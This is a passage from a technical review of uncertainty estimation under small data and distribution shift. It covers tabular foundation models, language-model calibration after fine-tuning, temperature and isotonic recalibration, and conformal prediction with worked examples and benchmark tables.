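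At full size, an ensemble of eight TabICL networks beat its average member on all 51 datasets in a standard collection. It also roughly matched the official TabICL model on classification, although each member trained for only 27.5% as many steps. Together, the eight members took 2.2 times as many steps as the official model, so the ensemble saves time if its members train in parallel, but it does not save computation.

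An ensemble cannot remove an error that all its members share, and these members all learned from the same simulator. But they disagreed more on real datasets with structures the simulator does not produce, such as grouped or time-ordered cases, so disagreement may give some warning that the simulator does not match the data.

### TabPFN against Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process also starts from a prior, but the user chooses it explicitly by selecting a kernel. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared Gaussian processes with TabPFN v2.5 on six mathematical functions and two real datasets. They used both methods' default settings and repeated each test with 20 random training sets.

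The table gives median interval scores, divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes, for 95% intervals on three of the functions with little noise. Lower scores are better. "Misses" is the part of the score that comes from outcomes outside the interval, and the rest is the interval's width.

| Function | Training cases | Gaussian process: score (misses) | TabPFN: score (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
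| Griewank, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.11 (0.00) | 2.46 (0.19) |
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.47 (0.02) |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 100 | 2.21 (0.58) | 2.08 (0.07) |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 400 | 1.59 (0.39) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 40 | 1.57 (1.52) | 0.66 (0.00) |
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 160 | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.16 (0.00) |

The Gaussian process's default kernel suits the Griewank function so well that 100 cases are enough for very narrow intervals. TabPFN's intervals on this function were about 2.3 standard deviations wide, not much narrower than the 3.9 or so expected from ignoring the inputs when outcomes are normally distributed. The default kernel fits the Rosenbrock function badly, and the Gaussian process gained little from the extra 300 cases, while TabPFN improved fourfold.

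On the buckling function with 40 cases, the Gaussian process made better point predictions than TabPFN, with a typical error of 0.17 standard deviations against 0.42. But its intervals were far too narrow, and almost all of its score came from true values that fell outside them. TabPFN's intervals were wide enough to cover its errors.

Each method did better on one of the real datasets. With ten training cases per input, TabPFN scored 1.59 against the other method's 2.06 on data about controlling an aircraft's elevators, and 1.20 against 0.97 on data from a simulated robot arm.

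Changing the default kernel greatly improved the Gaussian process on the Rosenbrock function, while changing TabPFN's settings made no meaningful difference. A user who knows something about the curve can therefore build that knowledge into a Gaussian process more easily than into TabPFN. TabPFN needs less effort and, on larger problems, much less time. With 40 inputs and 1,600 cases, it took about 5 seconds on a graphics card, compared with about 14 minutes for a Gaussian process on an ordinary processor. These results may not hold for newer versions of TabPFN, which had reached version 3.5 by September 2026.

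### Would another small dataset give a different answer?

A PFN's predictive distribution describes the next outcome. Users often want an average instead, such as the mean yield of a chemical reaction under certain conditions, and want to know how much the estimate depends on the particular cases in the context.

A pretrained model's prediction can depend heavily on which examples it is given. Shi and colleagues used TabPFN 2.6 to estimate whether a certain mutation makes a protein more or less stable, using 20 random contexts of 100 mutations each. Six of the estimates were positive and 14 were negative. They also estimated the effect of a job-training programme on people's earnings before it began. The true effect must be zero, but the estimates for one kind of participant ranged from −$676 to +$952.

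The estimates can also be wrong on average. On a simulated sine curve with 300 cases, the mean of 100 estimates at one point was 0.57, but the true value was 0.74. An interval that reflects only the spread of the estimates will then miss the true value too often.

Even the spread is hard to measure with standard tools. The ordinary bootstrap draws cases from the context at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. On the sine curve, this overestimated the variance by 64%, perhaps because TabPFN responds differently to repeated cases than to new ones. Drawing smaller subsets without repeats produced an estimate that was only 45% of the true variance.

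TabCUQ, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, leaves the inputs alone and changes the outcomes. It predicts each case in the context from the others, randomly flips the signs of the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions to get a new set of outcomes. It then runs the PFN on many such altered contexts. If s is the standard deviation of the resulting estimates and r is the largest distance of any of them from the original estimate, the 95% interval is

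original estimate ± (1.96 s + r)

The r is a margin that allows for bias. On seven real tasks with small contexts, intervals without this margin covered the reference value 61% to 84% of the time on average, depending on the set-up, while TabCUQ's intervals covered it 97% to 100%. The reference values came from models fitted to much larger samples, because nobody knows the true averages.

The intervals were about twice as wide as those of an ideal method that knows the true bias and variance. Some of the extra width is built into the method, because if 100 altered contexts give normally distributed estimates around the original one, chance alone makes r about 2.7 times s. That more than doubles the interval's width even when there is no bias. The proof of coverage applies to kernel regression, a simpler method that averages nearby cases, and not to PFNs.

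### Detecting harmful shift

The simulators used to train PFNs usually draw the context and the queries from the same source, so the training data usually don't include queries that differ from their context. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a warning system called CALD that needs no labels for the new cases.

CALD uses a batch of new cases, 128 in the tests, and a separate set of familiar cases with known labels, called the anchor set. It briefly retrains the last layers of the PFN to predict the anchor labels correctly and to give different predictions from the original PFN's on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the anchor cases, these goals conflict and the loss on the anchor set stays high. If the new cases are very different, the PFN can change its predictions for them with little effect on its anchor predictions, so the anchor loss falls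 further.

CALD sets its alarm threshold by repeating the procedure on batches known to be familiar. It raises an alarm when the anchor loss for a new batch is below the 5th percentile of those results. With 50 familiar batches, the probability of a false alarm when nothing has changed is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 14 datasets. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points on seven of them. With TabICL, the system detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of those seven and 71% on the other, a heart disease dataset. With TabPFN, it detected only 19% of shifted batches on one set of tissue images.

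False alarms were common when the inputs changed but accuracy did not fall much. CALD with TabICL raised the alarm every time for hospital readmissions of patients with diabetes, although accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The 15 other detectors in the comparison had the same problem, and several raised the alarm at almost any change.

These results somewhat overstate performance, because the retraining speed for each dataset was chosen using data known to be shifted, though a fixed speed gave similar detection on average. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover choosing the speed this way. CALD is not designed to detect label shift or concept shift, and no detector can recognise pure concept shift from unlabelled inputs.

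### Why fine-tuning makes language models overconfident

Large language models are another kind of pretrained model that people adapt with small datasets. Usually they fine-tune the model, which means they keep training it on examples of the new task. To save computation, they often freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. The calibration error reached its lowest point early in training and then rose, while accuracy hardly improved.

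As in the logistic regression on six patients, a model that already answers the training questions correctly can still lower its log loss by becoming more confident. If it also becomes more confident in a wrong answer to a new question, and the probability it gives the correct answer falls from 10% to 1%, the loss on that question rises from 2.3 to 4.6.

To address this, Xie's group save a copy of the model from the early, better-calibrated stage. They then train again with one penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities and another based on how the copy groups similar questions. The table shows results after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for ARC-Easy itself and three tests with different questions.

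| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | Calibration error | With the penalties: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5 | 92.7% | 1.7 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7 | 92.2% | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3 | 77.6% | 9.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4 | 73.1% | 12.5 |

On CommonsenseQA, the ordinary model was right 72% of the time, and its average confidence was about 97% if all of its calibration error was overconfidence. The penalties halved the calibration error to 12.5 points. Xie and colleagues chose the early copy using a validation set, which also requires labelled examples.

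### Averaging over adapters

A Bayesian alternative is to average the predictions of all the adapters that are plausible given the fine-tuning data. The adapter is small compared with the whole model, so approximations such as the Laplace method become more practical. As with logistic regression, averaging lowers the confidence where the adapters disagree. Accuracy stays the same if they all favour the same answer.

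The adapters all share the same frozen weights, though. If the original model learned a false fact in pretraining and the fine-tuning data do not mention it, the model may repeat it with high confidence under every plausible adapter.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Another approach is to train the confidence estimate directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the correct option, which they call its accuracy. They then trained an adapter and a simple readout to predict this accuracy before the model answered. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

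Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but part of the difference may come from measuring confidence with a readout instead of words.

To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the answers:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / ln(number of options)

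Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always gives the same answer. It usually rises with accuracy, but it can also be high when a model nearly always gives the same wrong answer. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% and its consistency is 0.88.

On the medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation with confidence, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency.

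The likely reason is how similar the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test questions fell between types that were in the training set, while a medical test topic such as ophthalmology was new. When the models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence again followed consistency. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency even on arithmetic, so the explanation is not simply that accuracy is easy to predict in arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence matched accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training set.

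With a small fine-tuning set, a good correlation on familiar questions may therefore not carry over to new subjects, and errors made with high confidence are the most likely to go undetected. The experiment used fairly small models that answered without writing out their reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

There is also some evidence that a model's stated confidence can reflect more than how consistently it gives the same answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer, without special training. This confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers to the same question. For six of the 17 wrong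 answers, all three further answers agreed with the wrong one. The AUCs are imprecise because there were so few errors. The stated confidence also depended on the wording of the prompt, and asking again with an equivalent prompt moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 80%.

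## Correcting confidence with held-out data: recalibration and conformal prediction

Recalibration uses a calibration set to correct a model's probabilities, while conformal prediction uses one to build intervals or prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. Both can fail when the calibration set is too small or differs from the cases the model is used on.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections

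Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T. If the model gives label k the probability pₖ, the corrected probability is

pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For a yes/no question, the correction divides the log-odds by T. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. If a model is 95% confident in every calibration case but right in only 80% of them, the best T is the ratio of the two log-odds, 2.94/1.39 = 2.1. This T lowers the confidence of a later 99% prediction to 90%. Accuracy is unaffected because the most probable label stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the log-probabilities that always preserves the predicted labels.

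Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, for a yes/no question:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

Here a is the calibration slope, and b moves every prediction up or down, which helps if the model overestimates everyone's risk. Platt's original version also replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with the targets (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With 6 positive and 14 negative cases, the targets are 0.875 and 0.0625. Because the targets are never exactly 1 or 0, a stays finite even if the model separates the two groups perfectly.

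Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never mean a lower real one. It fits the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error. The algorithm sorts the cases by stated probability and averages neighbours whenever their outcomes are in the wrong order. For example, suppose six cases have stated probabilities of 10%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so both become 50%. The first two become 0% and the last two 100%. Every later case with a stated probability above 80% will then get 100%, based on only two cases.

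*Beyond ECE* (2026) tested corrections to predicted probabilities on 15 datasets, using a measure of the risk from confident mistakes. By this measure, the original probabilities were risky on six datasets, those corrected with Platt scaling on three, and those corrected with isotonic regression on 11.

### How many cases a correction needs

In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases on eight yes/no problems. Platt scaling had lower squared error than isotonic regression when the set had fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the model. With 1,000 cases or more, isotonic regression was as good or better. When a model was already well calibrated, recalibrating it on a small set with either method made its probabilities worse.

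Temperature scaling can work with fewer cases because it has only one number to estimate. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) used isotonic regression and Platt scaling to recalibrate language models' confidence in their answers to mathematics questions. Recalibrating with 50 examples reduced the calibration error substantially, though a stable improvement took more examples on two of the datasets.

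Fitting even one number, the temperature T, can fail when there are few calibration cases. If the model makes no errors on the calibration set, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted correction turns every prediction into a certainty. A model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of getting all of 20 calibration cases right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never increase confidence, or adding a mild penalty.

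More flexible corrections can more easily fit chance patterns in the held-out data. Matrix scaling, for example, lets the log-probability of each label affect the corrected score of every label, which requires fitting K² + K numbers for K labels. The table gives calibration errors for three image classifiers from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which made temperature scaling popular.

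| Images | Calibration cases | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling (numbers fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 5,000 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% (110) |
| 100 kinds of object | 5,000 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% (10,100) |
| 200 species of bird | 2,897 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 21.1% (40,200) |

Matrix scaling works well with ten classes, when it has about 45 held-out cases for each parameter it fits. With 100 or 200 classes, it has more parameters to fit than cases and makes calibration worse.

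How well a correction works depends on more than its number of parameters. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments. Plain matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling, but a version with the same number of parameters and added penalties that depend on the numbers of cases and labels ranked first for problems with several labels. For yes/no problems, smooth curves like Platt's did best. Staircase methods scored well on expected calibration error (ECE) but often worsened the Brier score, because they give the same probability to cases that the model had correctly told apart. On 832 yes/no problems with older kinds of model, no correction consistently beat leaving the probabilities unchanged.

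A fixed correction also assumes that the errors in use resemble those in the calibration set. Recalibrating the clinic's disease model on more clinic patients would leave its 50% unchanged, even though the correct figure in the general population is 8%. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, let the temperature depend on how familiar the case is:

T(x) = T × [1 + γ tanh(s × d(x))]

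Here d(x) measures how common the network's internal description of x was among correctly detected training objects. The calibration set determines s, and γ limits how far the temperature can move. With γ = 0.5, the temperature stays between 0.5T and 1.5T. The method beat fixed corrections for detecting objects around a car, on both familiar and shifted data, but it cannot help with concept shift.

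### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no attempt to repair the probabilities. It measures how large the model's errors usually are and makes the intervals wide enough to contain most of them. The split version has four steps:

1. Fit the model on the training set and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, calculate the error, such as the distance between the predicted and actual length of a hospital stay.
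3. Sort the errors. For a coverage of 1 − α, find the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call this error q.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With 19 calibration patients and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 3.1 days, a patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets an interval of 2.9 to 9.1 days.

The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the calibration and new cases carries no information. The new patient also has an error, although nobody knows it yet. The model did not train on any of these 20 patients, so the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 (assuming no ties). The interval contains the true stay exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19, that is, when its rank is at most 18. The probability of this is 18/20 =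 90%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows that it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

Nothing in the proof requires a good model. A poor one simply has larger errors and therefore wider intervals.

When a model predicts labels, the error can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. If q is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 30% of bronchitis and less than 10% of any other diagnosis, the prediction set is "pneumonia or bronchitis".

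When k is larger than n, there is no k-th error to use, and only an infinite interval has the guarantee. A finite interval requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least 9 cases for 90% intervals, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With 18 cases and a target of 95%, k is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, so the interval is infinite. With 19 cases, q is the largest error in the set.

Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set, but it refits the model for every possible outcome of the new case, which is usually too slow. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a compromise, the jackknife+, which leaves out each training case in turn and fits a model to the rest.

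### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% is an average over both calibration sets and new patients. A developer has only one calibration set, and its largest errors may be unusually small by chance.

To see how much this matters, replace each calibration error with the share of all future errors that are smaller. If the cases are independent and the errors have a continuous distribution, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The actual coverage is the share that belongs to q, so with 19 cases it behaves like the 18th smallest of 19 random numbers between 0 and 1. That has a known distribution, Beta(18, 2), with

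mean = 18/20 = 0.90
variance = (18 × 2)/(20² × 21) = 0.0043

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.07. For other sizes, the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

| Calibration cases | Error used | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Coverage for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 90% | 6.5 points | 74% to 99% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90% | 3.0 points | 83% to 95% |
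| 999 | 900th smallest | 90% | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

With 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve gives real coverage below 80%. This fits the rule of thumb in Simeone and Romano's review of using between 10/α and 100/α calibration cases, or 100 to 1,000 for a target of 90%.

A developer with fewer cases can be more cautious and use the largest calibration error, which makes the intervals wider. Coverage then falls below 90% only if every calibration error is among the smallest 90% of all errors. With n calibration cases, the chance of that is 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 29 cases.

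### Coverage for a particular kind of patient

Even with a million calibration cases, the guarantee is an average over patients, so good coverage of a common group can hide poor coverage of a rare one. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, a 90% guarantee for people exactly like her, but this is impossible without assumptions about the data. With continuous measurements, no calibration patient matches her exactly. Outcomes could be very different in a tiny region around her, and the calibration set would almost certainly look the same. An interval would have to be infinitely wide to guarantee 90% coverage in every such case. Assumptions can rule these cases out, but the calibration data cannot fully verify those assumptions.

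The simplest way to guarantee coverage for broad groups is to run the procedure separately in each one, but this leaves less calibration data for each group. A group that makes up 2% of a calibration set of 200 has four cases, which is too few for its 90% intervals to be finite. Merging it with a larger group makes the intervals finite but removes the separate guarantee.

### Weighting the calibration cases after a known shift

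Covariate shift breaks the step in the proof where every rank is equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues repair it with importance weights.

Imagine seeing the n calibration cases and the new one together, outcomes included, without knowing which is new. If case i is the new one, its inputs came from the distribution in use and all the others from the training distribution. The likelihood of this is

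p_use(xᵢ) p(yᵢ|xᵢ) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ p_train(xⱼ) p(yⱼ|xⱼ) = w(xᵢ) × Πⱼ p_train(xⱼ) p(yⱼ|xⱼ)

where w(x) is p_use(x)/p_train(x). The product on the right covers all n + 1 cases and is the same for every i. The probability that case i is the new one is therefore its share of the total weight:

Pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new)]

Without a shift, all the weights are 1 and every share is 1/(n + 1), as before. With a shift, the new error is like a random draw from the n + 1 errors, with the shares as probabilities. The value q is the error at which the running total of the shares, added from the smallest error up, reaches 1 − α. The new case's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and adds its share last.

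If that share is larger than α, the calibration cases' combined share is less than 1 − α and the interval is infinite. At the second hospital from the discussion of covariate shift, patients under 70 have a weight of 0.625 and older ones 2.5. With 20 calibration patients, 16 of them under 70, the calibration weights add up to 20. A new patient under 70 has a share of 0.625/20.625 = 3%, so the 90% interval is finite. A new older patient has a share of 2.5/22.5 = 11%, which is above the α of 10%, so the interval is infinite because four older calibration patients are too few to support the guarantee. With 100 calibration patients in the same proportions, the older patient's share drops to 2.4% and the interval is finite.

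Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on average when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and 82.2% of the time after an artificial covariate shift. Weighting raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because the weights reduced the effective sample size.

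They could use the exact weights in that comparison because they had created the shift. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, and a poor estimate weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also fails under concept shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas with a similar method for label shift, which weights cases by their outcomes.

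### How much coverage an unknown shift can cost

Barber and colleagues ask what remains of the guarantee when nobody knows the shift. Their weights wᵢ, between 0 and 1, are fixed in advance, for instance with lower values for older records. The new case has a weight of 1. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢDᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if case i and the new case swapped places. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same event. If the cases are independent, Dᵢ is at most 2dᵢ, where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

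Suppose that 50 old calibration cases are each at a distance of 0.2 from the new case, and 50 recent ones are each at a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most (50 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.04)/101, or 22 percentage points, so coverage with a 90% target is guaranteed to be at least 68%. If each old case instead gets a weight of 0.1 and each recent case keeps a weight of 1, the maximum loss falls to (5 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.04)/56, or 7 points, and the guaranteed coverage rises to 83%.

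Developers cannot calculate the bound because the distances depend on outcomes they have not seen. But it helps them choose weights, and it shows that a small shift can reduce coverage only slightly. A stronger version of the bound uses only the distances between the distributions of errors, so a change in inputs that the model does not use may not reduce coverage. If there is no shift, these fixed weights keep the full guarantee, whereas importance weights calculated for a shift that did not occur do not. For data that arrive in sequence, other methods adjust the intervals as misses accumulate.

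### Auditing an old model with a few new labels

Calibrating on a small labelled sample from the new setting restores exchangeability, whatever the shift. Ordinary conformal prediction then has the right average coverage even if the model is badly out of date, but it may cover shifted cases too rarely and familiar ones too often.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address this by training a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old model's top label is correct. This is an easier task than retraining the old model. For yes/no questions, their method works as follows:

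1. Split the new labelled cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, record where the old model is right and train the audit model to predict this from the inputs and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
3. Replace the old probabilities. If the audit model gives the old model a 60% chance of being right, the old model's label gets 60% and the other label 40%.
4. Run split conformal prediction with these probabilities on the second part.

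The guarantee of average coverage holds even if the audit model is useless, because the last step uses cases that neither model trained on. A good audit model makes the prediction sets larger where the old model is unreliable.

The group tested this on artificial data with five possible labels, where a tenth of the new cases had shifted, using 200 to 5,000 new labelled cases. They also used tumour images, 90% from the old hospital and 10% from a new one, with 200 to 2,000 labelled cases. Every method reached 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conformal prediction, with or without temperature scaling, covered too few of the hard cases. Retraining the old model improved coverage of those cases but made the prediction sets unnecessarily large, especially when there were few labelled cases. The audited sets covered the hard cases better and stayed small on average.

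A second version calibrates separately for cases that the audit model considers reliable and unreliable. Its guarantee for the truly unreliable cases is weaker by at most

(1 + α) × (share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group) / (share of cases that are truly unreliable)

If a tenth of the cases are unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all cases, the loss could be 1.1 × 0.02/0.1, or 22 percentage points. The bound is weakest for small groups, which are usually the reason for the audit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train with very few labels, and splitting those labels makes it harder.

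### Adding synthetic calibration cases

When real calibration cases are very scarce, a simulator or a generative model can supply more. Their errors may not resemble real ones, so simply pooling them with the real cases would lose the guarantee. Simeone and Romano describe GESPI, a 2025 method that Romano helped to develop, which limits the damage. It calculates three intervals:

- the ordinary interval from the real cases, at the target coverage of 1 − α
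- a narrower "guardrail" interval from the real cases, at a lower coverage of 1 − α − ε
- an interval from the real and synthetic cases together, at the target coverage

GESPI uses the pooled interval, but replaces it with the guardrail if it is narrower than the guardrail, or with the ordinary interval if it is wider than the ordinary interval. With 19 real patients, a target of 90% and ε = 10%, the ordinary interval uses the 18th smallest error and the guardrail uses the 16th. If these are 3.1 and 2.2 days, a pooled value of 2.6 days is kept, while 1.5 is raised to 2.2 and 4 is lowered to 3.1. Coverage is at least 80% on average however bad the synthetic data are, and close to 90% if they are realistic.

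With ten real cases and a target of 95%, ordinary conformal prediction gives an infinite interval. The method can still give a finite pooled interval, because its guardrail requires only nine cases when ε = 5%. But the guaranteed coverage is only 90% unless the synthetic cases are realistic. Even that guarantee holds only if the ten real cases are exchangeable with the new one, so synthetic data cannot replace labels from the new setting after an unknown shift.

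## How the methods compare as conditions move away from the training data

A method that gives reliable confidence estimates on ordinary test data may not do so when the data shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods under shift. Later studies in engineering, medicine and drug discovery used it as their starting point. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five strengths each. They also trained models to predict clicks from 37 million records of online adverts, then replaced some entries in the test records with random ones.

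The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted test sets. The figure in brackets is the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

| Method | Small photographs | Large photographs | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% (28.8%) | 10.2% (16.4%) | 9.7% (13.5%) |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% (18.0%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 11.3% (14.9%) |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4% (17.4%) | 4.3% (10.9%) | 8.5% (11.6%) |
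| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% (11.0%) | 3.2% (5.3%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

Every method's confidence became less reliable as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-out data, worked well on clean and slightly damaged photographs but much less well on badly damaged ones. On the adverts, it worked worse than making no correction.

Ensembles performed best on heavily damaged photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the advantage does not come simply from having more parameters. On the adverts, the ensemble's calibration error was no lower than the plain network's, but its Brier score was better at most levels of shift.

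### Seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift

These tests used artificial damage and predicted only labels. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, studied predictions of numbers, under shifts that engineers might actually meet. They compared 12 methods for making 95% intervals on seven public datasets. For most datasets, they picked one variable that could move beyond its old range in use, such as the age of concrete or the outdoor temperature at a power plant, and set up three levels of shift:

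- **No shift:** training and test cases come at random from the same range.
- **Soft shift:** both sets cover the whole range, but high values are rare in training and common in testing. A case one standard deviation above the average has an 18% chance of going into the training data, compared with 82% for a case one standard deviation below it.
- **Hard shift:** every test case lies beyond the training range. For example, the models learn from concrete up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older concrete, or learn from the coolest 75% of hours at the power plant and predict its output in the hottest 25%.

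For two datasets, the hard shift is instead a concept shift, and the inputs overlap with the training inputs. In one, jet engines develop a fault that was absent from the training data. In the other, the readings from an air-quality sensor move from autumn into winter.

The table shows average coverage over the seven datasets for nine of the methods. The "worst group" column gives the coverage in the worst band when the test cases are split into bands, for instance by age or temperature. Width is the average interval width as a share of the outcome's full range.

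| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Dropout sampling | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, conformal with varying width | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
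| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, conformal with constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of answered cases | 0.36 |

Without a shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset, as the theory predicts. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only modestly, but for most methods, coverage in the worst group fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. On three of the datasets, the groups were ranges of the shifting variable, so the average obscured the misses furthest from the training data.

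Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval covered only 40% to 75% of cases on average. Average coverage was 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the other two. Coverage tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets. The typical error grew by a factor of 1.4 for the power plant and 70 for the drag on a yacht's hull at high speed.

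### What each kind of model does beyond its range

A decision tree gives the same prediction for every case beyond its last split, such as "Is more than 20% of the wall glass?" Lawal and colleagues trained models to predict the energy needed to heat buildings. The training buildings had up to 25% glazing, and the test buildings had 40% and an average heating load of 25.4 kWh per square metre. The tree models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. Their intervals also stayed where they were at 25%, and contained the true load for only 2% to 4% of the test buildings. Conformal correction could not help, because it set the intervals' width from errors at 25% glazing and below, where the trees' predictions were about right.

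The neural networks extrapolate in straight lines because their units output zero up to a threshold and rise linearly after it. The combined curve is a chain of straight pieces, and the last piece continues indefinitely. This worked fairly well for the buildings, where the ensemble predicted 24.5. The ensemble's members disagree beyond the data only if their last pieces happen to have different slopes. Each member also predicts the size of the noise, but that prediction is untested outside the range of the training data.

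The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across the datasets, but they were too narrow and covered 60% of cases. Widening them all by the same factor could restore the coverage and keep the useful differences in width. Finding the right factor would probably require outcomes from the new conditions, since Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to the old data would work in the new ones. For the tree methods that predict quantiles directly, the correlation was only about 0.22, so the same adjustment would produce wide intervals that are little help in identifying risky cases.

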